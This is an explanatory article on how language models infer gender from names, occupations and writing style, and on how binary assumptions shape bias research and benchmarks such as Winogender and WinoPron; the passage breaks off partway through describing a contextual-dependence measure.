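# Gender inference in language models and the assumption of two genders

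## What it means for a language model to infer gender

Gender inference means assigning a gender to a person from indirect cues, such as a first name, a job or a style of writing. People do this constantly, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a request. The gender they assign is usually male or female.

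*ProText* (2026), by Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, is a set of English texts for testing models. In one of them, a note, the writer asks whether anybody knows Leslie's new address and wants to get a loveseat, some end tables and a desk to Leslie soon. The note uses Leslie's name four times and no pronoun for Leslie. A chatbot asked to polish the note might return a version that reads "I know she could use the furniture."

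Nothing in the original supports "she". Leslie is a gender-neutral name, meaning one that parents give to both boys and girls in substantial shares. The name is not evidence about whether a particular Leslie is nonbinary. Gendering means adding a gender that the text did not contain. Misgendering, a different error, means referring to a person by a gender or pronoun that contradicts the one stated or known. The rewrite would have misgendered Leslie if the note had said "he" and the rewrite had changed it to "she".

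### How the pronoun gets there

A language model produces text one token at a time, and tokens are often shorter than words. The model assigns each possible next token a probability given the text so far, written P(token | preceding text). A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) gives the example of "nonbinary", which a model may split into "non", "bi" and "nary". The probability of the whole word is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

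When the rewrite of the Leslie note reaches the words "I know", the plausible continuations include "Leslie", "he", "she" and "they". The model does not have to establish Leslie's gender first, because a pronoun only has to be a likely continuation. The rule for choosing among continuations can also turn a small difference in probability into a consistent choice of pronoun. Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.40 and "he" 0.38. A program that draws words in proportion to their probabilities will write "she" only slightly more often than "he", while one that always takes the most likely word will write "she" every time.

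English makes it hard to leave a person's gender open. Finnish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", but an English writer who wants to avoid specifying gender must repeat the name, restructure the sentence or use "they". The Leslie note repeats the name, which sounds clumsy, and a request to polish the note invites a model to fix the repetition.

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, such as books, news articles and forum posts. If "she" follows a certain name or job more often than "he" does in that text, the base model tends to learn the imbalance. Developers then usually apply alignment training to make the model helpful and harmless. In this stage, the model learns from example answers and from preferences (judgments about which of several answers is better). The aligned model still predicts the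 next word, but with different probabilities. An unprompted "she" from a chatbot may therefore come from the original text or from alignment training. To tell which, a researcher needs to compare the same model before and after alignment training.

### Sex, gender and a dispute that measurement can leave open

Researchers on this subject mostly use "sex" to classify bodies as male or female by traits such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy. Intersex people have traits that do not fit neatly into either class. "Gender" is the social category, such as man or woman, and the expectations a culture attaches to it, while "gender identity" is a person's own sense of their gender. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex recorded at birth, and a cisgender person's matches it. Nonbinary people have a gender that is not exclusively male or female. Some transgender people are nonbinary,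 but many are men or women.

Singular "they" refers to one person. It can mean that the writer does not know the person's gender, or it can be the pronoun the person goes by, so a model that writes "they" for Leslie has not necessarily classed Leslie as nonbinary. Neopronouns are newer English pronouns, such as "xe" and "ze", that some people use in place of "he", "she" or "they".

People disagree about whether there are more than two genders. In *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) describe what they call the "folk" model, in which gender is binary, unchangeable and physiological. They reject it because intersex, transgender and nonbinary people exist and because many cultures recognise more than two genders. They prefer the philosopher Judith Butler's account, in which people construct gender through repeated acts, including speech.

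The United States government takes nearly the opposite position. Executive Order 14168, published in the Federal Register as *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (2025), recognises two unchangeable sexes, states that gender identity "does not provide a meaningful basis for identification", and tells federal agencies to write "sex" and not "gender". The White House did not keep to this distinction on November 6, 2026, when it posted that official policy recognises "only two genders", as The Catholic Herald reported in *White House declares US government recognises only two genders* (2026). Four years earlier, the Biden administration had introduced an "X" marker for passports.

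Germany, by contrast, created a "diverse" entry for intersex people at the end of 2018, after a ruling by its constitutional court, according to the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency's *Male – Female – Diverse*. A further law, in full effect since November 2024, made it easier for transgender, intersex and nonbinary people to change their gender marker, as the German Embassy in Dublin explains in *Declaration under the Self-Determination Act*. Only 16 countries recognise a nonbinary or third gender, according to Equaldex's crowd-sourced list, *Legal recognition of non-binary gender*.

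In a 2023 survey of more than 5,000 Americans by PRRI, a research organisation that polls on religion and politics, 65% said that there are only two gender identities and 34% said that there are many. In a November 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of American adults said that sex at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman, and 31% said that the two can differ. These are separate questions, because a person can think that someone born male may be a woman and also think that "man" and "woman" are the only possibilities.

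Researchers can study what models do without resolving these questions. Under the executive order's definitions, Leslie is either male or female and the note does not indicate which, so "she" is a guess. It is also a guess on Devinney and colleagues' view, with more ways of being wrong. A researcher can count how often a model writes "he", "she", "they" or the name again, and people on both sides can accept the count, though they will disagree about what the model should have written.

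### Three claims that need different evidence

Complaints about language models and gender often combine three claims: that models follow stereotypes, that they offer only two genders, and that this affects what people believe. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

Stereotyped assignment means choosing a gender because a name, job or trait is culturally associated with it. Researchers can test for it by changing only the cue, such as replacing "nurse" with "mechanic", and checking whether the balance between "he" and "she" shifts. Most American nurses are women, so a model that writes "she" for most nurses may be matching the workforce. Whether it looks biased or accurate depends on whether a study compares its output with equal shares of "he" and "she" or with employment statistics, so the study has to state which baseline it uses.

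A model has a binary default if it treats male and female as the only possible answers when gender is not stated. A test for this must allow some other answer, such as "they", a repeated name or a question back to the user. Many tests do not, including forced-choice tests in which the model must pick from a list containing only "male" and "female". Such a test cannot show whether the model would have given only those two answers without the restriction.

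An invented example shows how far apart these two properties can lie. Suppose that two models complete the sentence "The nurse said that ___ would be late", and then the same sentence about a mechanic, with these probabilities:

| Model | Person in the sentence | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nurse | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| A | mechanic | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| B | nurse | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
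| B | mechanic | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Model A shows no stereotype about these jobs, since the occupation doesn't change its pronouns. Yet it gives "he" and "she" a combined 98% of the probability. Model B gives "they" the highest probability for both workers, but when it uses a gendered pronoun, that pronoun matches the stereotype seven times out of eight (0.35 ÷ 0.40 = 0.875).

A forced-choice test on the same models removes "they" and rescales the remaining probabilities. Model A then gives "she" 50% for both jobs, which is a perfect score. Model B gives "she" 87.5% for the nurse and 12.5% for the mechanic. The test correctly detects B's stereotype, but removing "they" hides that A is much more binary than B.

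A researcher who keeps "they" in the test but looks only at the raw probability of "she" makes a different error. For Model B, that probability is 0.30 lower for "mechanic" than for "nurse", compared with a difference of 0.75 in the forced choice. Training a model to say "they" more often would shrink the raw gap further, even if its remaining uses of "he" and "she" stayed just as stereotyped.

Reading gendered text from language models is claimed to strengthen people's assumption that everyone is a man or a woman. Testing this requires an experiment, because model output alone cannot establish an effect on readers. The experiment would randomly assign participants to read gendered or neutral text and then measure their beliefs, preferably again some weeks later. A correlation between chatbot use and this belief would be weak evidence, because heavy users may already differ from other people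 and because opinion changes for many reasons. PRRI found that belief in only two gender identities rose from 59% in 2021 to 65% in 2023. ChatGPT was released during that period, but the figures do not show that it contributed to the rise.

### What researchers have mostly measured

There is a lot of research on gender bias in language technology. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) covers 304 papers. But nearly all of this research assumes two genders.

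Devinney and colleagues documented this by reading 176 papers and recording separately how each one defined gender and how its methods treated it. The first round covered 126 papers gathered in mid-2020 from existing bibliographies, and the second covered a random sample of 50 from a search for papers from 2020 and 2021. In the first round, 118 papers (93.6%) considered only men and women, as did 41 (82%) in the second, for a total of 159, or about 90%. Hafner and colleagues repeat a figure of "over 93%" for the whole survey, but it applies only to the first round. Close to half of the papers in each round never explained what they meant by gender.

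Researchers often used binary methods for practical reasons. They wanted results they could compare with earlier work, and the earlier datasets had two labels. Some had tried to include singular "they" but found it hard to distinguish from the plural. About a fifth of the first-round papers and a third of the second-round papers acknowledged that gender is not binary but still used binary methods.

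More recent work looks much the same. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed ten years of papers from four leading venues and found 151 that dealt with gender bias. Of these, 138 used only binary gender, although 114 of the 138 acknowledged this as a limitation. The two surveys covered different collections of papers, so comparing them does not establish a trend.

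The binary leaves some people out of the data, and it is also built into the measures of bias. The most common measure in Devinney and colleagues' survey, used in 72 papers, compared a system's accuracy for women and for men. Others relied on matched pairs such as "king" and "queen", or placed words along a line with male at one end and female at the other. On such a line, zero bias means the midpoint, and a word like "nonbinary" has no position of its own. Calado, in *Some Myths About Bias*, argues that methods of this kind treat bias as zero-sum and assume an idealised symmetry between the genders. Model A in the table would satisfy these methods completely. Only two of the 176 papers measured bias as erasure, meaning the absence of a group from what a system represents.

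Two gender categories are enough for some purposes. A study of whether a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men can use only these categories and still find a real injustice. Binary tests have also produced a large and useful body of evidence on how models assign gender by stereotype. But they provide almost no evidence on whether models assume that there are only two genders. That evidence comes from the much smaller number of studies that gave models a way to answer something other than "he" or "she".

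## Asking models to assign a gender to a first name

The most direct way to study gender inference is to give a model a first name and ask which gender it goes with. Most such tests accept only "male" or "female" as an answer. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) added a third answer, "neutral", for gender-neutral names such as Leslie. Developers have since replaced the five language models in the study, so its scores are out of date. Its design is still useful because it shows how much a result depends on what counts as a neutral name.

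### A test with three labels

You and colleagues took first names from birth records in the United States, the Canadian province of Alberta and France. Each record lists a name, a birth year and a gender, either female or male. The researchers labeled a name female in a given year if at least 85% of the babies who received it were girls, male if at least 85% were boys, and neutral if girls and boys each made up at least 10%. A name's label could therefore change over time. Victory, for example, was male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016.

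Neutral names are scarce in the older records, so the researchers balanced the data. For the United States, they drew 300 male, 300 female and 300 neutral names for each year from 1914 to 2022, or 98,100 entries in total. The Alberta sample had 6,552 entries and the French one 11,040. They set aside roughly a tenth of each sample for testing.

The five language models were GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku. Each received a name, a definition of each of the three labels and an instruction to answer with one of them. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned three smaller, older models (BERT, RoBERTa and CharRoBERTa), which means they trained them further for the single task of assigning these labels to names. They did this with the labelled entries they had not set aside.

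These are the percentages of US names that the five language models and BERT classified correctly from the first name alone:

| Model | Male names | Female names | Neutral names | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.6 | 96.7 | 16.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 99.7 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 13.0 | 67.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64.6 | 85.8 | 53.3 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.7 | 30.0 | 71.7 |
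| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.5 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 88.1 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 seldom answered "neutral" for names that were neutral according to the records. Both scored within two percentage points of 66.7% overall, which is what a model would score if it classified every male and female name correctly but never answered "neutral". The other two fine-tuned models, like BERT, classified about 90% of neutral names correctly.

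The researchers then repeated the test with the birth year included. This helped BERT slightly, but Claude 3 Haiku's score on neutral US names fell from 30.0% to 7.0% and Llama 3's fell from 13.0% to 6.1%, even though the year identifies the period whose naming habits apply. GPT-3.5's score barely changed, and Mixtral's rose by three points. Llama 2's overall accuracy improved from 36.0% to 47.9%, mainly because it classified more of the male and female names correctly.

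The drop was steeper for names whose label had changed over the decades. You et al. collected 3,996 such entries from the US test data. GPT-3.5 classified 31.8% of the neutral ones correctly without a birth year and only 3.9% with one. Adding a birth year may make the request look less like a question about a name and more like one about a particular person, who would have a gender, but the study did not test this explanation. The instructions also differed, since only the version with the year told the models that names could carry different labels in different years.

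Giving the models five labelled examples helped some of them. On the same changing names, without birth years, GPT-3.5's score on neutral names rose from 31.8% to 43.6% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 25.9% to 39.3%, but Mixtral's fell from 32.1% to 16.8%.

### What counts as a neutral name

Two of the labelling rules overlap. A name whose bearers are 88% girls and 12% boys is female under the 85% rule and neutral under the 10% rule. In their discussion of limitations, You and colleagues define neutral names by the 10% rule alone, which suggests that this rule took precedence, but they do not say how they resolved the conflict.

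There is a larger problem with names outside the overlap. The study's rules classify a name given to girls 80% of the time as neutral, but the instructions defined a female name as one "predominantly associated with females" and a neutral name as one not predominantly associated with either gender. In ordinary English, 80% is predominant, so a model that followed the instructions closely would answer "female", and the researchers would mark it wrong. They report a single score for all neutral names, from those split evenly to those split nine to one, so readers can't tell how many of GPT-3.5's errors were of this kind.

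*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, uses a different definition. It counts a name as neutral only if girls and boys each make up at least a quarter of its bearers. Its list of the 25 most common neutral names includes Leslie, along with Jordan, Casey and Riley. The same model could do badly on the 10% definition and well on this one.

The loose definition also makes the comparison with BERT misleading. BERT could learn where the researchers drew the line from 78,480 labelled US entries, whereas the language models had only the word "predominantly" to go on. BERT may also have benefited from repetition, because many names appear in the data for more than one year, and the researchers do not report keeping all the entries for a name on the same side of the training-test split. If Leslie in 1950 was in the training data and Leslie in 1951 was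 in the test data, BERT could classify the second entry correctly by memorizing the first.

Llama 2 scored almost perfectly on neutral names because it answered "neutral" to almost everything, including about 98% of the male names. A program that printed "neutral" every time would have scored 100% on the neutral names and 33.3% overall, close to Llama 2's 36.0%. You and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback taught Llama 2 to prefer inclusive answers. That is possible, but they did not test Llama 2 before that training, and other models in the study that had been trained to follow instructions showed the opposite pattern.

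In their abstract, You and colleagues write that most of the language models scored under 40% on neutral names. Three of the five models did so on the US data and four on the French data, but most did not on the Alberta data, where Claude 3 Haiku scored 57.6%, Mixtral 68.3% and Llama 2 100%.

Even a perfect score would not show whether a model assumes that there are only two genders. The birth records contain only girls and boys, so "neutral" means that a name's bearers are a mixture of the two. A model could correctly label Leslie a neutral name while treating every actual Leslie as either a man or a woman. You and colleagues present their third label as a step towards more inclusive gender prediction. It improves on forcing every name into one of two classes, but it still doesn't represent people who are neither men nor women.

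### Why two-label tools look reliable

GPT-3.5's overall accuracy of 68% comes from a sample in which a third of the names are neutral, a larger share than in real populations. Gardner and Brown-Schmidt (2024) note in *Biased inferences about gender from names* that most English first names have a strong gender association and that androgynous ones are relatively uncommon in the United States.

If only 5% of names were neutral (an assumed figure) and the rest were half male and half female, GPT-3.5 would score (0.475 × 91.6%) + (0.475 × 96.7%) + (0.05 × 16.0%), or about 90%, with the same accuracy on each class. BERT would score about 87%, and Llama 2 would drop to about 9%. GPT-3.5 would therefore overtake BERT, which had beaten it by 20 points, because its failure on neutral names would have little effect on its overall score.

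Accuracy looks higher still when a test leaves out neutral names. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) asked four models whether each name on its lists of men's and women's names belonged to a man or a woman. The models were right 98% to 100% of the time. This was a sensible way to check the lists, which were needed for another experiment, but it is not evidence that models can tell a person's gender from a name.

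Commercial and academic name-to-gender tools existed long before chatbots, and most of them look names up. *The Legibility Gap* (2026), a study of academic authorship, used several. The gender-guesser software library relies on a hand-compiled list of names. Genni can take a surname or country into account and returns male, female or unknown. Genderize.io, a commercial service, returns "male" or "female" with a probability and the number of records behind it. A probability near 0.5 indicates a unisex name. *The Legibility Gap* followed the common practice of assigning each name the more probable gender, which labels a name that is 51% female as female.

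These tools also do well when the names are familiar. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compared how two of them, three language models and a research assistant classified the gender of cited political scientists, most of them Western. Each tool and model agreed with the assistant on at least 97% of the political scientists that both had classified.

Accuracy falls for non-English names. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Genderize.io and a rival service, Namsor, disagreed on 3.5% of English names and 13.2% of Persian ones. A manual check of 200 names found that Namsor was 97.5% accurate on English names and 86% accurate on Persian names. Pipal and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Lockhart and colleagues of 19,924 scholars who stated their own identities. The best tool misgendered 43% of the Chinese women in that survey.

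The same survey included 139 nonbinary scholars, and every tool misclassified all of them. They made up 0.7% of respondents, so misclassifying them all lowers a tool's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Newer models that can answer "Unknown"

Pipal and colleagues also tested newer models on much harder names. They drew 10,000 Chinese given names, spelled in the Latin alphabet, from a dataset of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies. Men and women share many of these spellings. The researchers took equal numbers of names from four groups, in which women made up less than 20%, 20% to 50%, 50% to 80%, or more than 80% of the people with the name. In March 2026, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate the gender of an author with each name and to answer "Male", "Female" or "Unknown".

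Haiku answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of the names and Gemini for 71.6%. When they chose a gender, it matched the majority of the name's bearers 85.1% and 87.7% of the time, respectively. Genderize.io labelled 79.3% of the names but matched the majority on only 70.4% of those. The models were more accurate partly because they answered "Unknown" for difficult names. Haiku and Genderize.io were equally accurate on the 735 names they both labelled, but Gemini was still about seven percentage points more accurate than Genderize.io on the names those two both labelled.

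This looks very different from the results for GPT-3.5 two years earlier, when the model rarely answered "neutral". The models may account for some of the difference, but the names and the available answers also differed. "Neutral" describes how parents use a name, while "unknown" means that the name does not settle the person's gender, so a model can answer "unknown" even for a name that leans clearly one way.

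Haiku's caution also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. They tried four versions of the request on 200 Chinese names:

| Version of the request | Share of names Haiku labelled male or female | Accuracy on those names |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 8% | 94% |
| Added a description of research on Chinese publishing | 67% | 75% |
| Asked which gender the name is more commonly associated with | 100% | 55% |
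| Added five labelled examples | 49% | 77% |

Gemini moved in the same direction, from 26% to 81% with the third version. Asking which gender is more common presupposes that one of them is, and Haiku then answered every time, with accuracy not far above chance. A change of wording can therefore make the same model appear almost completely unwilling to assign a gender or completely willing. These results are a limited guide to ordinary use, because a user who asks for a polished email doesn't explicitly offer "Unknown" as an option.

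Haiku and Gemini Flash are not their makers' most capable models. The researchers did not offer "nonbinary" as an answer, and they acknowledge that their classification does not represent nonbinary people. The results are good evidence that some newer models can decline to guess, but they do not establish which genders a model treats as possible when it declines.

### Using names to count people

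Researchers infer gender from names because they often have no other information about it. A historian of science may have a million author names and no way to ask the authors their gender. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* accepts that asking people is more accurate and more ethical, and objects that inferring gender from names confines everyone to two genders. But it defends automated inference as unavoidable for large historical collections.

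The defence is that a tool can mislabel individuals and still give a nearly correct total. Suppose women make up 30% of the authors in a field, and a tool mislabels 5% of the women as men and 5% of the men as women. It will count (0.30 × 0.95) + (0.70 × 0.05) = 32% women, which is only two points off because some errors cancel out. A researcher who knows both error rates can recover the true share, (0.32 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.30, but the tool has still misgendered one author in 20.

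*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption that the error rates are known. Researchers can learn them only by asking people, and the answers from one group do not apply to another. Lockhart and colleagues' respondents, for example, had written for English-language social science journals and mostly lived in the United States. Error rates measured on them would be a poor guide to those for users of an Indian website. Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany, so even the same name can need a different answer in each country.

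Ambiguous names are another problem, and Gautam and colleagues criticize both usual ways of handling them. If a tool rates the name Miaoran as 60% female and the researcher counts everyone called Miaoran as a woman, the errors all go in the same direction. If the researcher drops ambiguous names instead, the remaining people may not resemble the original group.

*Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three commercial services, found that accepting only high-confidence predictions reduced mistakes among the remaining names but excluded many more people, disproportionately those from Asian countries. *Inferring gender from first names*, a study of cancer researchers, could not establish a reference gender for 18.1% of the authors in its sample. Hyphenated Asian names made up 43.8% of that group but only 3.8% of the authors whose gender it did establish. Letting a language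 model answer "Unknown" has the same drawback of excluding some groups more than others, even if each "Unknown" is sensible.

The arithmetic above cannot recover the number of nonbinary people, because a tool that never outputs "nonbinary" gives a researcher no count to correct. Adding a neutral class of names would not help much. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which only half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their names chose a gender-neutral one, and parents who choose a neutral name cannot know their child's later identity.

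Gautam and colleagues accept studies of how people perceive names and of what models associate with them, such as a demonstration that a model links Marius with "he". They consider it unacceptable to publish findings about real people when names are the only evidence of those people's gender. They endorse an older rule from the study of naming, that inferences should be "to the givers of these names, not to their bearers". Birth records fit that rule well, since they document what parents did.

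*Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English* (Gautam, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes the argument about names and extends it to pronouns, which do not correspond one-to-one with gender either. This affects the most obvious alternative to name inference, which is to use people's stated pronouns. In *Gendered male and high-income country authors dominate publication*, researchers looked for the published pronouns of 498 authors and classified as nonbinary anyone who used "they" or a combination of pronouns. This method can at least find nonbinary people, and it relies on something people chose to state. But some people who use "they" may not call themselves nonbinary, and some nonbinary people use only "he" or "she".

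The ban that Gautam and colleagues propose seems too broad when a researcher is comparing men and women and has checked the error rates on a sample of the same population. There are few alternatives to inferring gender from names when the authors being studied are dead, and an estimate with a known error is better than none. Their objection is much stronger against tools that label individuals, because the errors can't cancel out. Being right on average doesn't help when a program addresses a particular customer as "Ms" because of a first name. If the customer has stated a pronoun, the program doesn't need to guess, although whether models then keep to that pronoun is a separate question.

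### How people infer gender from names

People also assign a gender on little evidence. Gardner and Brown-Schmidt had 457 American participants read about a character who, for example, woke up early to walk the dog, and then finish another sentence from its opening words. Participants saw either the character's first name, the full name or only a last name such as Smith. The first names ranged from strongly masculine to strongly feminine. The researchers counted the pronouns in the completed sentences.

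Participants who saw only a last name wrote "he" in 82% of their answers and "she" in 8%. In most of the rest, they avoided a pronoun by repeating the name or writing about something else. Singular "they" was infrequent. First names narrowed the gap, but participants still wrote "he" for androgynous names that leaned feminine, such as Jackie. For those that leaned masculine, such as Chris, they were more likely to avoid a gendered pronoun than to write "she".

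Some people use "he" for a person of unknown gender, so the pronouns alone do not prove that participants imagined men. In a second experiment, with 1,351 participants, the researchers asked for each character's gender some time after the story and provided an empty box, where participants could write that the story had not specified it. When given only a last name, which carries almost no information about gender, participants still answered "male" 80% of the time. Only 7% of the answers were neither male nor female, including those from people who had forgotten the character.

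*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar result from a small comparison of how people and a tool called genderComputer judged user names from a programming website. In 17 cases where the tool could not assign a gender, people labelled 14 of the names male and three female. The site's users are mostly men, so "male" may often have been a good guess.

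These experiments suggest that guessing is not unique to machines. Haiku declined to assign a gender to most of the ambiguous Chinese names, while the American participants rarely declined even when they had only a surname. However, the tasks differ too much to rank people against models. The participants were writing about characters in stories or recalling them, and a question about a character's gender implies that the character has one, whereas Haiku's prompt included the word "Unknown". A fair comparison would give people and models the same names and instructions.

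Gardner and Brown-Schmidt found that people's guesses lean male, but You and colleagues reported only whether each answer was correct. It is therefore unclear from their scores whether the models mostly mistook neutral names for male or for female ones.

### Writing style and names as cues

A name is only one cue to a chatbot user's gender. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) compared names with writing style. The researchers collected 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version included features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and "we" or "our". The other was more direct and used "I" or "my". In 95% of a sample of 60 rewrites, most of the human judges agreed that the task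 had stayed the same.

The researchers sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small version of Llama 3. The versions with features associated with women tended to get replies that were easier to read and less formal, most clearly for emails and job applications. The politeness of the replies did not differ significantly, even though that of the requests differed greatly.

To test names, the researchers added an instruction to sign off with one of 20 common first names, ten associated with men and ten with women. They combined each kind of name with each style of writing. The name had almost no effect on the replies, while the effect of style stayed about as large as before.

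The experiment does not establish that the models inferred the user's gender from style, although Van Koevering and Field propose that models may use style as a proxy for gender. "Let's compose an email together" might draw a more conversational reply than "Compose an email", whoever was asking. The researchers ruled out simple copying as a full explanation, since the complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply. But the models could still have reacted to style in other ways unrelated to gender. An instruction to sign as Mary is also weak evidence of the user's gender, since the user may be writing on Mary's behalf.

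The researchers' examination of the Llama model's internal activity does not establish whether the model treats style as a form of gender. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the numbers inside a model. The probes identified the style of the request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender association of the sign-off name with 71.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Both were easiest to identify at the same layer of the model, which the abstract presents as a sign of shared mechanisms. Yet the researchers also conclude that the two occupy largely separate directions within that layer, as one would expect if the model did not treat style as a form of gender. The gap in accuracy may arise because the probes used an average over the whole request, and a single name contributes much less to that average than phrases spread throughout the text.

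Despite these doubts, people who write in a style more common among women may still get plainer documents, whether or not the model has classified them as women, and changing the name at the bottom will not reveal the problem. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that signs of identity in users' writing altered models' answers on medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. The models recommended higher salaries for women than for men.

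Style may not always outweigh names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked three models to infer users' race from several kinds of cue. GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 9.7% of cases from dialect, in 8.6% to 35.6% from names, depending on the test, and in 99.3% when users stated their race. Names can therefore outweigh style for a different model and trait. Van Koevering and Field tested only names in a sign-off, while OpenAI's study of users' names in ChatGPT examined a more direct case.

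## Which pronoun models choose when gender is not stated

Unlike most first names, most English job titles don't indicate gender, so nothing in the word "mechanic" requires a model to write "he". Jobs are also convenient to study because researchers can compare a model's pronouns with employment statistics or with surveys of what people believe about each job.

### Sentence tests built on occupations

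*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Winogender schemas, a widely used set of sentences for testing coreference systems, which are programs that work out which person or thing a pronoun refers to. The set has two sentence templates for each of 60 occupations. In one paramedic template, the paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" must be the paramedic. The other ends with "even though she was already dead", so "she" must be the passenger. Replacing "she" with "he" or "they" doesn't change the right answer, so a system whose answer changes with the pronoun is relying on gender.

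The worker is the right answer in half of the sentences, so an accurate system would link each pronoun to the worker 50% of the time. A system built on hand-written rules did so for 72% of the sentences with "he", 29% of those with "she" and 1% of those with "they". For a neural network, the figures were 87%, 80% and 36%. Women made up 38.5% of American managers, yet none of the three systems in the study identified any manager as a woman. Rudinger and colleagues warned that their sentences could show gender bias in a system but not prove its absence.

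The sentences also had flaws. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (*WinoPron*, 2024) counted 89 templates that used the subject form of the pronoun ("he"), 27 that used the possessive ("his") and only four that used the object form ("him"). About 17% needed rewording to work with singular "they", because English has "he was" but "they were". The researchers wrote a replacement set of 360 templates, 120 for each form, that all work with "he", "she", "they" and the neopronoun "xe".

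All nine systems tested scored lower on the new set, by about ten points on average. Object forms were the hardest, and a system's bias for "him" could differ from its bias for "his". Two specialised coreference systems did little better than chance with "they" and far worse than chance with "xe". The language model FLAN-T5 handled all four pronouns about equally well, which shows that the ambiguity of "they" does not make trouble with it unavoidable.

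Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested four chatbots on similar sentences in which the pronoun could refer to either person. For example, they asked who was late in "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". The models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". They mentioned the ambiguity only 5% of the time, although three of the four mostly identified it when asked directly.

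The pronoun choices correlated more strongly with people's beliefs about jobs than with employment statistics. The difference was clear for "he" (0.67 against 0.50) but slight for "she" (0.49 against 0.46).

### Adding a sentence about someone else

All these tests give a system one short passage on its own, but real requests usually come with other text. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested how much this difference matters. They turned the 360 WinoPron templates into a fill-in-the-blank task for five open models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS 20B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

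One item reads "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The model had to replace BLANK with "he" or "she". Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers listed "he" first in half of the runs and "she" first in the rest.

They gave each model the sentence by itself and then after a sentence about the other person. In this example, the mechanic first tells the customer that "her car would be ready in the morning", or "his car" in another version. The customer's gender is not evidence of the mechanic's, so it should not affect the answer. As a control, they tried unrelated openings such as "The sky is blue."

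When the sentence stood alone, GPT-OSS chose "he" and "she" about equally often. Phi-4, Gemma and Qwen leaned towards "he", and Llama leaned slightly towards "she". The researchers compared these choices with an earlier survey, covering 279 of the templates, that measured how strongly people associate each role with women. The choices correlated with the stereotypes in every model except Gemma.

Adding the sentence about the other person eliminated most of those correlations. Only Llama still showed a significant correlation, which was weaker than before and appeared only when the added pronoun was masculine. In most of the models, the other person's pronoun became the best predictor of the answer. All five tended to repeat it, and a feminine pronoun affected the answers more than a masculine one. The unrelated openings generally had much less effect.

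Even in the isolated sentences, the order of the two options usually predicted the answer better than the stereotype did, so the stereotype's effect was not strong to begin with.

The models may also have misread the sentences. When Kumar and colleagues asked which of the two people BLANK referred to, the models were right between 45% and 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up the two people, and a model that confuses the mechanic with the customer will tend to give the mechanic the customer's pronoun. Larger models may make this mistake less often. The study did not compare the models with people. In a different kind of failure, other people's pronouns can distract a model from a pronoun that the text has stated.

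### What "irreducible" dependence means

The simplest explanation for these results is that the models repeat the previous pronoun in the text. To check this, Kumar and colleagues paired the templates. In one template of each pair, the text gives the customer's pronoun and the model fills in the mechanic's. The other template swaps the two roles.

For each arrangement, let M be the share of cases in which the two pronouns match minus the share in which they differ. M is 1 if they always match and −1 if they never do. Each person also has a lean, which is the share of "she" minus the share of "he". The researchers' measure is then:

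ΔC = |M₁ − M₂| − (change in the mechanic's lean + change in the customer's lean)

Both changes are absolute differences between the two arrangements. The dependence is called "irreducible" if ΔC is above zero, which means the link between the two pronouns changed by more than changes in how often each person gets "she" could explain.

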